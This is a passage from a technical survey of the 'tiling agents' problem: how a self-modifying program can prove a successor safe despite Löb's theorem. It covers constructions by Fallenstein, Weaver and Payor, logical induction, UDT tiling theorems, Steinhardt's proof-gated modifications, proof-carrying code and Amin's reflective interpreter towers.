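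Researchers have kept looking for agents that avoid this problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write that the study of tiling for agents that must prove things about their actions "faced serious obstacles due to Löb's Theorem". They instead study agents that maximise expected utility, and credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

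## Which constructions let a program approve a successor as strong as itself?

A parent can approve a child that uses a weaker proof system, but a countdown through weaker and weaker systems ends after finitely many generations. An endless sequence of systems, each trusting the next, would avoid this limit, but it fails because of the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a task to a later one.

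### An endless sequence of trusting agents

Suppose infinitely many agents, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, share the task of pressing a button. Agent 1 uses the proof system S₁, agent 2 uses S₂, and so on. Each system has axioms stating that whatever the next system proves is true. No system has an axiom stating that its own proofs are true, so Löb's theorem does not directly rule this out. Each agent presses the button unless it finds a proof, in its own system, that a later agent will press it.

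Agent 1 then reasons as the single agent in the paradox did. Agent 2 will either press the button or prove in S₂ that a later agent will, and S₁ trusts S₂, so agent 1 waits. Every later agent does the same, so no agent presses the button, although every system has proved that one will.

So if a program can generate the whole sequence, the systems cannot be sound and also trust each other completely. A working construction must limit the trust, change what the agents must prove, or give up certainty.

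### A countdown from a number that does not exist

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* contains two endless sequences in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's proof system falls below a fixed strength. The first limits what a parent trusts. A simplified version uses the set theory ZFC, in which nobody has ever found a contradiction. Number all the proofs in ZFC, and let x be the number of the first one that ends in a contradiction, if there is one. The system Kₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom:

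*If x exists and is greater than n, then Tₓ₋ₙ is consistent.*

Here T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on are the tower built on Peano arithmetic, in which each system can prove the one below it sound. A parent that uses K₅ can prove that K₆ is consistent:

1. The parent checks the first five proofs in ZFC and finds no contradiction, so x must be greater than 5 if it exists.
2. If x exists, the parent's own axiom implies that Tₓ₋₅ is consistent. Tₓ₋₅ can find x by calculation and can prove that Tₓ₋₆ is consistent. It can therefore prove everything that K₆ proves, so K₆ is consistent.
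3. If x does not exist, ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that every system in the tower is consistent, so it also proves everything that K₆ proves. Again K₆ is consistent.

K₆ can prove the same about K₇, and so on for ever. If ZFC is consistent, every extra axiom is true because it concerns a number that does not exist, and the countdown never ends because it has no starting number.

For some goals, the parent only needs to know that the child's proof system is consistent. Suppose the child proves in K₆ that a program will never open a locked account. If the program did open one, K₆ could also prove that by tracing the run up to that point, and so would be inconsistent. A parent that knows K₆ is consistent can therefore believe the child's proof. It could not, on that basis, believe a proof that someone will eventually press a button, because a consistent system can prove false claims of that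 kind.

The systems still get weaker, although they never fall below Peano arithmetic. The argument also works for only one n at a time. To show that it works for every n, an agent would have to know that no proof in ZFC, however long, ends in a contradiction, and none of these systems can prove that.

### Parametric polymorphism

In the second construction, which Fallenstein devised, all the agents use the same system. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the system never specifies. For every statement φ(κ), there is an axiom:

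*If κ is greater than 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.*

The parameter κ acts as a hidden level of trust. A proof has to work for every value of κ, just as a polymorphic function works for every type of data.

The system refers to its own proofs, but it is sound for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms require nothing, so they are true. If all the system's theorems are true when κ is 5, then the new axioms are true when κ is 6, and so are all the theorems. The same step works from any whole number to the next, so soundness follows by induction.

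An agent can use a version of it for safety goals. Suppose an agent may act only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps, and it wants to build a child that follows the same rule and takes over after one step. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. Otherwise, the child will have proved that nothing bad happens in the κ steps after it takes over, so the parent can conclude that nothing bad happens in the first κ − 1 of them. The parent can check the one step before the handover directly, which brings the total to κ. It can therefore approve the child, and the child can approve its own child by the same argument.

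The parent can check its own next step, but it never proves that the steps after the handover are safe, because it cannot rule out that κ is 0. Only the designers can conclude that those later steps are safe, because they know that the proof holds for any κ and can set κ to a million or any larger number.

Parametric polymorphism suits goals that a system can violate at some definite moment, but it does not ensure that anyone ever finishes a task. Suppose the task is again to press a button, and the agent must prove "someone presses the button, or κ steps go by first". An agent that always waits can prove this. If κ is 0, the statement is true because the time is already up. Otherwise, the agent's later self will have proved the same statement, which the agent can trust for κ − 1. The proof is correct for every κ, yet nobody ever presses the button.

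### Model polymorphism in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* adapts this idea to the HOL4 theorem prover. Their tool for getting from "provable" in the inner system to "true" in the outer one is "proof-producing" because it constructs an ordinary proof for each statement φ instead of adding a new rule to HOL4. HOL4's existing kernel checks each proof, so a mistake in the tool cannot create a false theorem.

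Much of the work goes into making sure that φ means the same thing in the inner and outer logics. In the inner logic, φ is a string of symbols, which Fallenstein and Kumar interpret in a model whose types are sets. A claim about lists of numbers is useful in the outer logic only if the sets that represent lists match the outer logic's own lists. The tool therefore builds an interpretation of the types and constants in φ and proves that it matches their counterparts in the outer logic.

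The model requires a large cardinal, an infinite set big enough to serve as a universe for the inner logic. For the inner prover to use the same tool on a further copy, that universe must contain another large cardinal. A series of successors would therefore use up one universe per generation, just as the agents in the tower use up one system per generation.

Model polymorphism replaces the fixed number of universes with a variable, just as κ replaced a fixed level of trust. The successor proves its result for any number of nested universes, and a parent that assumes one more can use it. For this to work at every level, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. ZFC cannot prove that this hierarchy exists, though set theorists study much stronger assumptions. The assumption concerns only mathematics. The tool carries out one inference for a HOL4 user, and someone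 still has to show that a successor's code acts only on the proofs it finds.

### Weaver's assertible statements

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) asks the parent to prove assertibility, which is weaker than truth. A statement is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Weaver's systems can infer Aφ ("φ is assertible") from φ but have no general rule for inferring φ from Aφ. They also do not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, because two justifications might depend on each other.

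These limits prevent self-reference from causing a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, because Aφ follows from φ. But it would also not be assertible, by the definition of L. So L is false. Normally one would then conclude that L is assertible and reach a contradiction, but that step requires assuming that L either is or is not assertible.

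Weaver adds an axiom that the system's main axioms are assertible. Since the rules of proof preserve assertibility, the system can then prove the single statement that all its theorems are assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system still cannot infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical statement, or that such a statement is assertible.

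An agent can use this if its designers adopt Weaver's *box rule*, under which Aφ permits every action that φ permits. Suppose a machine uses an assistant to search for proofs, and the assistant reports a proof of φ in the machine's own system. Without a rule like this, the machine has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though the report already establishes that the check will succeed.

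Weaver shows that it would not be enough for the designers to let "φ is provable" permit whatever φ permits. The machine might prove "φ is true or φ is provable" without finding out which. Or it might prove that every case of a general claim has a proof without being able to prove the general claim itself. Assertibility handles both problems. Ignoring the word "provable" altogether would be dangerous. Peano arithmetic proves that if it can prove its own consistency, it can also prove 0 = 1. Removing the references to proof turns this into "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

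Delegation is harder because the parent has to approve all of the child's future decisions, not just one report. Weaver first suggests letting the child think but not act, which turns it back into an assistant. If the child must act, he introduces an infinite sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater by one than the next. The parent may act only if it can prove that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The child may act if it can prove, in the system it shares with the parent, that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over. Whatever the system proves is assertible, so the child's proof adds one more level and gives the parent the κ₁ levels it needs.

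Whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, so the κs are not ordinary numbers. The axioms about the κs are still consistent with the other axioms, because any proof uses only finitely many axioms about the κs, and ordinary numbers can satisfy those. For example, the first thousand κs could be 1,000, 999, and so on down to 1. Weaver remarks that the two sequences in *Tiling Agents* have a similar "nonstandard flavor" and thinks a standard solution is unlikely to exist unless someone restates the problem.

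Another drawback of the construction is that its axioms only weakly constrain the meaning of A. Weaver notes that they remain consistent if every sentence counts as assertible, so they do not by themselves connect "the goal is assertible" with anyone achieving the goal. Weaver's second theorem supplies a connection for arithmetic, but a designer would need a similar argument about medicine deliveries before relying on the box rule.

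### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, keeps the proof system the same but changes what the parent has to prove. Each program in his model answers whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. The designers want every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate.

In the obvious design, a program is *good* if every chain of accepted successors that starts with it consists of chocolate-takers. The first program accepts a successor Y if it can prove that Y is good. It cannot accept itself, because it would have to prove, for every Y, that if there is a proof that Y is good, then Y is good. By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove that every Y is good, including a program that refuses chocolate.

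Payor replaces "good" with a different property, which we can call *good\**:

*X is good\* if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, there is a proof that Y is good\*.*

The definition refers to itself, but only inside "there is a proof that", which Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences allows. The new program takes the chocolate and accepts Y if it finds a proof that Y is good\*. This program is itself good\*, because it takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that are provably good\*. That argument is a two-line proof that the program is good\*, so the program accepts itself.

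The parent has proved only that a safety proof will exist whenever a successor comes along, not that the successor will be safe. *Working through a small tiling result* notes in a footnote that the step from good\* to good requires the assumption that the proof system is sound. The designers have to make that assumption, once for every generation, and it is what permits them to run the program.

It would not be enough for the proof system to be consistent. Let T be Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". T is consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but its new axiom is false. T proves that every statement has a proof, including the statement that the chocolate-refuser R is good\*. Take a program X that accepts the chocolate and accepts only R as its successor. T proves that X is good\*, so Payor's program would accept X, and the generation after X would refuse the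 chocolate. The obvious design, using the same faulty system, would reject X, because T proves from the chain between X and R that X is not good. Payor's program can approve its own copy because it requires less of a successor, but with a faulty proof system this weaker requirement can lead to a refusal two generations later.

The change also works only for some goals. Suppose a program passes the test if it presses a button or hands over to a successor for which there is a proof of passing. A program that always hands over to a copy of itself then passes if and only if there is a proof that it passes. Löb's theorem implies that such a statement is provable, so the program passes even though it never presses the button. In the chocolate problem, by contrast, every program must do something itself before it hands over.

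Payor calls the result brittle and credits the idea to someone who proposed it about 13 years earlier. His program accepts the obvious design and every successor that design accepts. But it rejects a program that searches for a proof that there is a proof that its successor is good\*. To accept that program, the parent would have to infer that the inner proof exists, which again requires trusting its own system. Two programs that look equally careful to the designers can therefore get different verdicts because one uses more levels of nested proof.

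### Relative trust

People who first meet this obstacle often suggest that the parent might not need to prove that its child is reliable, but only that the child's reasoning is reliable *if* its own is, since nobody expects a person to prove their own sanity before they act.

It is often easy to prove that a child's proof system is as reliable as its parent's. If both use the same system, the statement is trivial. If the child uses a different one, the parent can try to show how to convert the child's proofs into its own. Milawa takes this approach by requiring a proof that each new checker accepts only what the old rules could prove. A million proofs, each showing that one system is as reliable as the one before, together prove that the last is as reliable as the first. If the designers have good reasons to trust the first system, they have the induction that the long-chain argument requires.

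But a relative proof doesn't show whether the parent's own reasoning can be trusted, and it may be weak evidence that the child is reliable. For example, the faulty system T proves that T is inconsistent. It therefore also proves "if T is consistent, the child is reliable" for every possible child, because it can refute the condition.

The other difficulty is how to act on a conditional conclusion. The designers could let the parent take an action b if it proves "if T is consistent, then b achieves the goal". Suppose the child follows this rule too. The child's proofs now use the consistency of T as a premise, so the parent can trust them only if T together with this premise is consistent. That claim is stronger than the consistency of T, and the parent's premise does not imply it. Both agents now use a stronger theory, but the parent still cannot approve a child that uses the same theory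 as itself. If the premise instead covers all of the agent's reasoning, including its use of the premise, the system asserts its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

Relative trust thus lets people outside the chain extend their confidence from one generation to the next. An agent inside the chain can act on it only if the designers wrote the agent to install any successor at least as reliable as itself.

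### Logics without one of Löb's conditions

Another possibility is to look for a kind of reasoning to which Löb's theorem does not apply. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) examines formal logics of knowledge and belief and lists four conditions that together produce the theorem. The agent can form self-referential sentences about its own knowledge. If it knows an implication and its premise, it also knows the conclusion. It knows every theorem of its logic. If it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

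The most widely used logics of knowledge meet the last three conditions and also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Once the agent can form self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows everything, including contradictions. Ahrenbach argues that banning such sentences would make the logics unsuitable for human-like agents. He also argues that nearly all logics of this family have the second and third conditions built in. The fourth condition is the easiest to question, because people often seem to know something without knowing that they know it. He proposes two replacement logics that avoid the theorem.

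The parent in the tiling model cannot use this escape, because "known" there means "proved in T", and T can reproduce the calculation that checks whether a proof exists. An agent could drop the fourth condition only if its decisions depended on some other kind of belief, and its designers would then have to explain why that kind of belief is a good reason to act.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

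An agent that tolerates some risk could accept less than proof. A reader of Payor's post suggested accepting a successor if the chance of failure in each generation is provably below a limit, with limits that shrink quickly enough. If the limit is one in a thousand for the first generation and halves with each generation after that, the total risk over infinitely many generations is at most two in a thousand. Payor answered that one would still need a reason to trust the probabilities.

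Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied in 2013 how far an agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Their result had started the argument between Muehlhauser and Steinhardt. An agent cannot have exact knowledge of its own probabilities. Let L be the sentence "my probability for L is below one half". If the probability is below one half and the agent knows this, it should be certain of L, so the probability is 1. If the probability is one half or more and the agent knows this, it should be certain that L is false, so the probability is 0.

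An agent can provably avoid the contradiction by being slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. Probabilities can be assigned consistently so that whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The agent can know each of its own probabilities to a million decimal places, but may be unsure whether one is exactly one half. For example, it gives L a probability of exactly one half, but is unsure whether that probability is slightly lower.

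This is an improvement on logic, where the corresponding statement about truth leads to a contradiction. However, the proof shows only that such an assignment exists, and no computer could calculate it. Knowing one's own probabilities is also different from knowing that they are good, and a version of the procrastination paradox reappears in this setting.

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano described *reflective oracles* in 2015. These oracles allow agents to have well-defined beliefs about other agents of the same kind. But an agent with such an oracle can look up what any program will do, including its own successor, which conflicts with the Vingean principle.

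### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a method that a computer can run, at least in principle, to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as it has more time to compute. A program that does this is called a *logical inductor*. Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Traditionally, an agent's beliefs count as rational only if nobody can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Demski and colleagues explain that this test is too strict for an agent with limited time to calculate, because a bookmaker who already knows all the logical consequences of the agent's beliefs can always take its money. A logical inductor has to pass an easier test, that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

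This leads to a form of self-trust. Given that its future self will assign φ a probability of at least 90%, the inductor's present probability for φ approaches at least 90% over time. If it did not, a trader could repeatedly buy φ in such cases and sell it later at a profit. The inductor does not have to work out its future self's reasoning, so this form of trust respects the Vingean principle.

This trust is approximate and builds up over time, unlike the parent's step from "the child has proved it" to "it is true". The theorem gives no date by which the inductor must be trustworthy on a particular question. Its earliest beliefs can be almost anything, and traders who lose money early on can distort its beliefs many times before they run out of money. An agent that must decide this year whether to replace itself cannot tell from the theorem whether its beliefs about the replacement are already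 good.

### Tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues prove theorems about whether an agent has any reason to change itself. They use updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before its latest observation. Other agents may want to bind themselves in advance because they can foresee that they will later choose differently, but a UDT agent should not have that motive.

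In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. The tiling theorem for this version has a very short proof. If results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, any plan that includes self-modification has an equivalent without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything at the start and never has to trust a later self.

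In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately when it needs it, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It wins $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it probably chooses red the other time, red looks better now, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that such coordination failures don't happen.

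The most informative of their theorems concerns this second version. Imagine a warehouse program that could, on Monday, fix in its code what it will order on Friday, or leave the choice to its Friday self. The argument has five steps:

1. Fixing Friday's order has the same expected value as going through the same motions on Monday and then placing that order anyway. This is a fairness assumption, which excludes a world that rewards or punishes self-modification as such.
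2. That value is no higher than the value of the best combination of an action on Monday and an order on Friday.
3. The agent expects an order that someone picks by maximising expected value to do at least as well as the best combination, although it does not know which order that is.
4. The agent is certain that its Friday self will not fall into a trap like the one with the buttons, so that the order which looks best on Friday is also the best partner for Monday's action.
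5. The agent is certain that its Friday self will choose by maximising.

So leaving Friday's choice open is at least as good as fixing the order in advance. The agent does not know what it will order and trusts its later self because of how that self decides, as the Vingean principle requires.

The third assumption is nearly as demanding as the prediction it replaces. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A spectator can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing the precise value of its next move, but the agent in the theorem needs an estimate as good as one made after the calculation. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which raise again the problem that Christiano and his co-authors studied.

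The theorem also has narrower limits. A modification can fix only one response and cannot cause further modifications. Demski and colleagues think this restriction can be relaxed, but expect some limit to remain, because an agent that changes itself permanently will never have seen all the consequences at any finite time. The Monday and Friday selves also share the same initial probabilities and goals. The theorem therefore shows that the agent has no reason to restrict its own later choices, but not that it would recognise a better reasoner built on a different design. It also rules out only a *strict* preference for self-modification, so the agent may be indifferent between modifying itself and not.

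A technical note posted online, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to remove the third assumption. It first allows the agent to misjudge the value of its future choice by ε, and shows that this can make self-modification look better than it is by at most ε. It then uses an agent that learns from repeated decisions, and argues that the agent's average error shrinks to zero. The argument still needs an extra condition, either on how the agent's responses to different observations depend on one another or on how much the agent explores. Even if the proof is correct, the average over endless rounds can go to zero although the agent makes a serious mistake in round ten, so the result is weak protection when one bad modification could be irreversible.

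Whether UDT agents would keep their design outside these assumptions is still in dispute. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* called the claim that they would a conjecture, and thought it was probably false. UDT also needs a starting set of probabilities. *Coherent Care*, an essay preparing for a further tiling theorem, considers this a real drawback because it is unclear, for example, which mathematical truths the agent should know at the start. The problem is worse for a logical inductor, because its starting beliefs are close to arbitrary and UDT would keep referring back to them.

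Demski has since worked on a version in which different instances of the agent can communicate, an idea he credits to Garrabrant in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025). He now prefers probabilistic tiling to the search for a proof-based solution, partly because its assumptions look less suspicious to him. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors still describe their theorems as mathematical sketches and expect even the improved results they hope for to be "woefully unrealistic".

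## Is it enough to demand a proof with every new program?

In 2013, Jacob Steinhardt doubted that safe self-modification needed special constructions in logic. He agreed that a program cannot approve a successor merely because the successor will act only on proofs. But he thought MIRI was developing a subfield of logic to make this naive strategy work, when it could use a less naive one and read the literature on similar problems. He proposed that the program choose successors that are easy to verify, and install one only if it comes with a proof of safety.

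### Steinhardt's scheme

Steinhardt described a program that repeats three steps:

```
while true:
    action := chooseAction(world_state)
    world_state := propagate(world_state, action)
    utility := calculateUtility(world_state)
```

Here `utility` is a number that measures how good the current state is. To improve itself, the program replaces `chooseAction` with a new procedure, `chooseAction2`. Steinhardt's example of a condition to verify is that, after some finite time, utility must always be higher with the new procedure than it would have been with the old one.

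Fallenstein confirmed that no method can check this condition for every possible `chooseAction2`, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem.

But the program chooses which replacements to consider, so it can stick to those it can check. Steinhardt suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and building a model that over-approximates how the world can change. The model includes a step from one piece to another if some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. Because there are finitely many pieces, a computer can search the whole model. Steinhardt expected critics to say that this would severely hamper the program. He answered that such techniques had been extraordinarily successful at reasoning about fairly complex systems.

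Suppose the program controls a water tank that holds between 0 and 100 units. The proposed controller adds up to 5 units per step when the level is below 50, and drains up to 5 otherwise. Three pieces are enough:

| Piece | Level now | Controller's action | Level after one step | Possible next pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 or more, below 50 | Adds 0 to 5 | 0 or more, below 55 | Low, Middle |
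| Middle | 50 or more, below 55 | Drains 0 to 5 | 45 or more, below 55 | Low, Middle |
| High | 55 to 100 | Drains 0 to 5 | 50 to 100 | Middle, High |

If the tank starts in Low, it always stays in Low or Middle. The level therefore never reaches 55, and the tank cannot overflow. The proof covers every sequence of amounts the controller might add or drain. The model also allows some steps that cannot happen, such as going from 10 units to Middle in one step, but these don't change the conclusion because Middle is also safe.

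A cruder model might fail to prove this. If a single piece covered the whole tank, the model would have to allow for the possibility that the controller adds 5 units when the level is 98, so the program would reject a safe controller. The program could then try smaller pieces or propose a different controller.

Steinhardt's own condition requires a little more. Suppose utility is the amount of water in the tank, and the old controller never keeps more than 40 units. The new controller might not be better, because "up to 5" includes adding nothing. But if it always adds at least 1 unit when the level is below 50, the level reaches 50 within 50 steps and never falls below 45 afterwards. The new controller then does better than the old one at every step from step 50 onwards.

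The controller can also be far more complicated than the proof. For example, a neural network could predict demand and choose how much to add or drain, while a few lines of ordinary code force its choice into the permitted range. The table then applies to any network, even one that nobody understands. This is the best case for Steinhardt's approach, because the program can keep improving the network without making the proof harder.

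### When controllers can install other controllers

Suppose that a controller can also install a new controller. The state of the system then includes the program in charge as well as the water level. The table's first row relied on the controller adding at most 5 units when the level is below 50, which is true of one particular program. If controllers could install anything, the model would have to include a program that adds 5 units at every level, which would create a path from Low to overflow. To rule this out, a gate has to check each new controller, and the model must cover every program that the gate would accept.

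The simplest gate accepts only controllers that are easy to check by calculation. If levels and amounts are whole numbers, a controller can be a list of 101 entries, one for each level from 0 to 100. The gate reads the list and rejects it if any entry breaks the flow rule, which is to add 0 to 5 units when the level is below 50 and drain 0 to 5 otherwise. The table covers every list that the gate could accept. As long as the gate never changes, the tank will not overflow, however many times one list replaces another. Even the program that proposes the lists can prove this, because the gate's code compares each entry with the flow rule.

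If controllers are arbitrary programs, the gate can require a proof that the new controller obeys the flow rule and installs others only through the same gate. Each proof covers only the new controller's own code, so it can exist even if that controller will later install others. If the proof system is sound, the designers can conclude by induction that the tank will never overflow. The controllers cannot reach this conclusion within the same proof system, but the gate doesn't require them to.

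The flow rule excludes some good controllers. For example, it might be sensible to fill the tank to 90 before a drought. A more permissive gate could require a proof that the tank will never overflow once the new controller takes over. But if this controller can install others through the same gate, the proof must cover them too, and the controller's builder can assume only that each will come with a proof. The builder then faces the Löbian obstacle, which is that completing the proof would require inferring that the tank won't overflow from the existence of a proof that it won't.

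Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from the strategy Steinhardt proposed, requiring a proof with every modification. She objected that it seemed unable to establish the safety of the successors MIRI cared about, which would go on to build others. Steinhardt's example with finitely many pieces fits the flow rule, and he was right that this kind of gate works. Fallenstein had in mind a gate that checks the whole future, and she was right that such a gate runs into Löb's theorem. Whether Steinhardt's kind of gate is enough depends on whether designers can find a rule like the flow rule for the task they care about.

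### The cake and the puppy

To test the disagreement, another commenter in the thread imagined an AI that controls a robotic arm inside a box. The box contains ingredients and tools for making a cake, along with a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. It also vetoes any plan whose result it cannot predict, so the arm may not throw tools that could bounce off the walls. The commenter stipulated that the goddess Athena had removed all bugs from the module, the compilers, the operating system and the hardware.

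The AI's cakes are not very good, so its designers let it replace its own code. The only restriction is that the safety module must approve the replacement, so a proposal could even remove the module. The commenter asked whether this put the puppy in danger, or whether the AI was safe but unable to improve much. One reader chose the second answer, because the module's designers had not planned for self-modification. The commenter then asked whether the module would really refuse to let the AI replace bubble sort with merge sort, a faster sorting method.

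A module that can only predict the movements of an arm might well reject the change. But a gate that checks proofs could easily approve it, because the two methods return the same sorted list. The proof would be about lists and not mention the puppy. The rest of the program would receive the same results sooner. It might consider more recipes in the same time, but each plan would still have to pass the safety module.

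Replacing the planner is a bigger change, since a better planner will produce different plans. But the gate only requires a proof that the new program still sends every plan to the safety module and obeys every veto, which doesn't take a theory of good cakes. Verifiers can prove such facts about how a program's parts are connected.

Replacing the safety module is harder. Suppose the AI proposes a module that predicts bounces accurately and so allows the arm to toss a spoon into the sink, which the old module would block. Because the two modules disagree, no proof of equivalence exists. The gate instead needs a proof that every plan allowed by the new module but blocked by the old one is safe. That proof might be possible if the new module works by calculating how objects bounce. If it allows whatever it can prove safe in the gate's own proof system, Löb's theorem rules out the direct argument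 that those plans are safe.

A mistake here would also do more damage. Someone else in the thread pointed out that a wrong prediction about a single action affects one situation, but a wrong prediction about a change to how an agent decides affects every later one.

### Proof-carrying code

Steinhardt's demand for a proof with every modification closely resembles proof-carrying code, a 1990s method for running programs from strangers. George Necula introduced the term in his doctoral thesis. One of his former students explains the method in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay about AI agents that exchange skills as software.

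The recipient of a program first publishes a safety specification. The program's author sends the code with a formal proof that it meets this specification. The recipient's checker works out what must be proved about the code it received, then confirms that each step of the proof follows a permitted rule. If every step is valid, the recipient runs the program. An attacker cannot use a proof taken from another program, because it will not match the code.

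This arrangement gives the hard work to the author, who understands the program best. The recipient has to trust little more than the checker and its rules.

Other defences leave gaps that a proof can close. A digital signature shows who sent a program, but not whether it is safe. For example, a new maintainer took over the popular JavaScript package event-stream and added malicious code that ran only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. A signature would not have revealed this, because the package came from its maintainer. A sandbox limits what a program can do while it runs, but it often can only stop a program that has already started to misbehave, and it cannot show that the program gives correct answers.

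Most of the original work on proof-carrying code concerned memory safety, which roughly means that a program uses only the parts of memory it has been given. This property is the same for every program, and compilers for suitable languages can produce the proof automatically. Proving that a program computes the right answers takes much more work, and the programmer usually has to supply insights that are not obvious even to other programmers. The method's success with memory safety therefore supports Steinhardt's claim about simple rules, but it is weaker evidence about goals such as keeping a town supplied with water.

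### Reasonable reflection

Proof-carrying code usually protects one program from another. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the same idea to a program that changes itself. In computer science, *reflection* is a program's ability to inspect and modify itself.

Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters. An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. In a reflective tower, a second interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on. A program at the bottom can change the interpreter that is running it. Researchers built several such languages from the 1980s onwards, but found it very hard to prove anything about programs written in them. Usually one can replace `1 + 2` with `3` without affecting the result. But if a program can examine its own code, it can tell the two apart and behave differently. Mitchell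 Wand showed in 1998 that in one such language, two expressions are interchangeable only if they are identical except for the names of their variables.

Amin argues that reflection became unmanageable because nobody could check the changes, and that proof checkers and language models now make checking them practical. In the proposed design, a person, a language model or a search program proposes a change and supplies evidence for it. Nobody has to trust the proposer, because a gate mechanically checks the evidence against a policy that states what it must show about each change.

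In the tower, the evidence is a proof in Lean and the policy requires a *conservative extension*, meaning that every expression that already had a value must keep it. In the tower's language, a function comes before its inputs, so `(+ 1 2)` gives 3. The expression `(2 3 4)` normally has no value, because 2 is not a function. A proposer can change the interpreter's rule for applying functions so that a number multiplies whatever follows it. Then `(2 3 4)` gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The gate admits this change because it adds new values without changing existing ones.

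Another proposal would double every numerical result. `(+ 1 2)` would then give 6 instead of 3, so the change cannot be proved to be a conservative extension, and the gate rejects it before it reaches the running program.

As with a compiler that repeatedly compiles itself, the guarantee holds over any number of versions. It is slightly looser than a compiler's guarantee, because later versions can give answers where earlier ones gave only errors. The policy is still very restrictive. If the first interpreter had wrongly given 4 for `(+ 1 2)`, the gate would require every later version to give 4 as well.

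To allow for such cases, the policy can change. The gate between a user's program and its interpreter applies a policy stored one level up. A proposer can change this policy, but only through the next gate, which applies a policy stored one level higher. The designers therefore do not have to decide in advance which changes will always be acceptable.

However, each change to a policy is only as safe as the policy that governs it. Suppose somebody wants to replace "keep all existing values" with "keep all existing values except those on a list of known errors". The gate above needs a criterion for deciding which values belong on the list. If that criterion is wrong, only a still higher gate can correct it. At any moment, no other gate has checked the highest policy written so far. The proof kernel also stays outside the process, since Amin leaves it as the only part people must trust.

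Amin presents the design as a research programme. The five-page paper was an invited contribution to LICS 2026, a conference on logic in computer science, and comes with working code. Its open questions include the proof theory of iterated reflection, which studies towers of proof systems like the one Fallenstein and Soares described. If the levels of Amin's tower had to check one another's reasoning, and not just whether old values stay the same, they would lose strength from level to level in the same way.

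### What a fixed checker gives up

The designers could avoid these difficulties by never letting the checker change. The program could replace its planner, its predictions and its methods of searching for proofs, but every replacement would have to pass the original checker and leave it in control. The designers would assume at the start that the proof system is sound, so no program in the series would have to prove it.

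The designers could extend this to successors that run on other computers. The gate would accept such a successor if it contained an exact copy of the checker and could not act without its approval. The gate can check this condition from the successor's code, without establishing whether the checker's verdicts are true, which the designers have already decided.

This answer to the Löbian obstacle works only because it takes the decision to build a successor away from the program. An agent that acts only when it can prove the result will be good would not build such a successor on its own initiative, because it could not complete the proof. The designers have to give permission in advance. Fallenstein wanted AI 1 to be able to reason about AI 2 as its builders had reasoned about AI 1. With a fixed checker it cannot do this, which matters if AI 1 ever has to make a decision that its designers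 did not foresee.

A fixed checker limits the theorems the program can use, but this is probably the least important drawback. The designers can start with a very strong proof system, and few useful programs depend on facts that ordinary set theory cannot prove. Slow proof checking is not a serious problem either, because a program can adopt faster checkers, as Milawa does.

Errors in the checker are more serious. If nobody can replace the checker, its errors are permanent, while each generation of the program gets better at searching for anything the checker will accept. A small checker that researchers have verified in another system would reduce this risk.

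The specification is harder to protect, because it can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose workers replace the tank with a smaller one that holds 52 units. The proof that the level stays below 55 is still valid, but the new tank overflows. The gate will keep accepting controllers that are safe for the old tank, and it will reject the ones that the new tank needs. Someone has to update the specification, and a mistake in the update could undo every guarantee.

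In practice, people would make such changes. They would then be the gate one level up in Amin's tower, and the program would never have to approve changes to its own standard. This seems sensible while people can still understand the specification and have time to consider each change. It does not cover the case in the long-chain argument, where AI 999,999 works on principles that no human understands.

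### Two claims of impossibility

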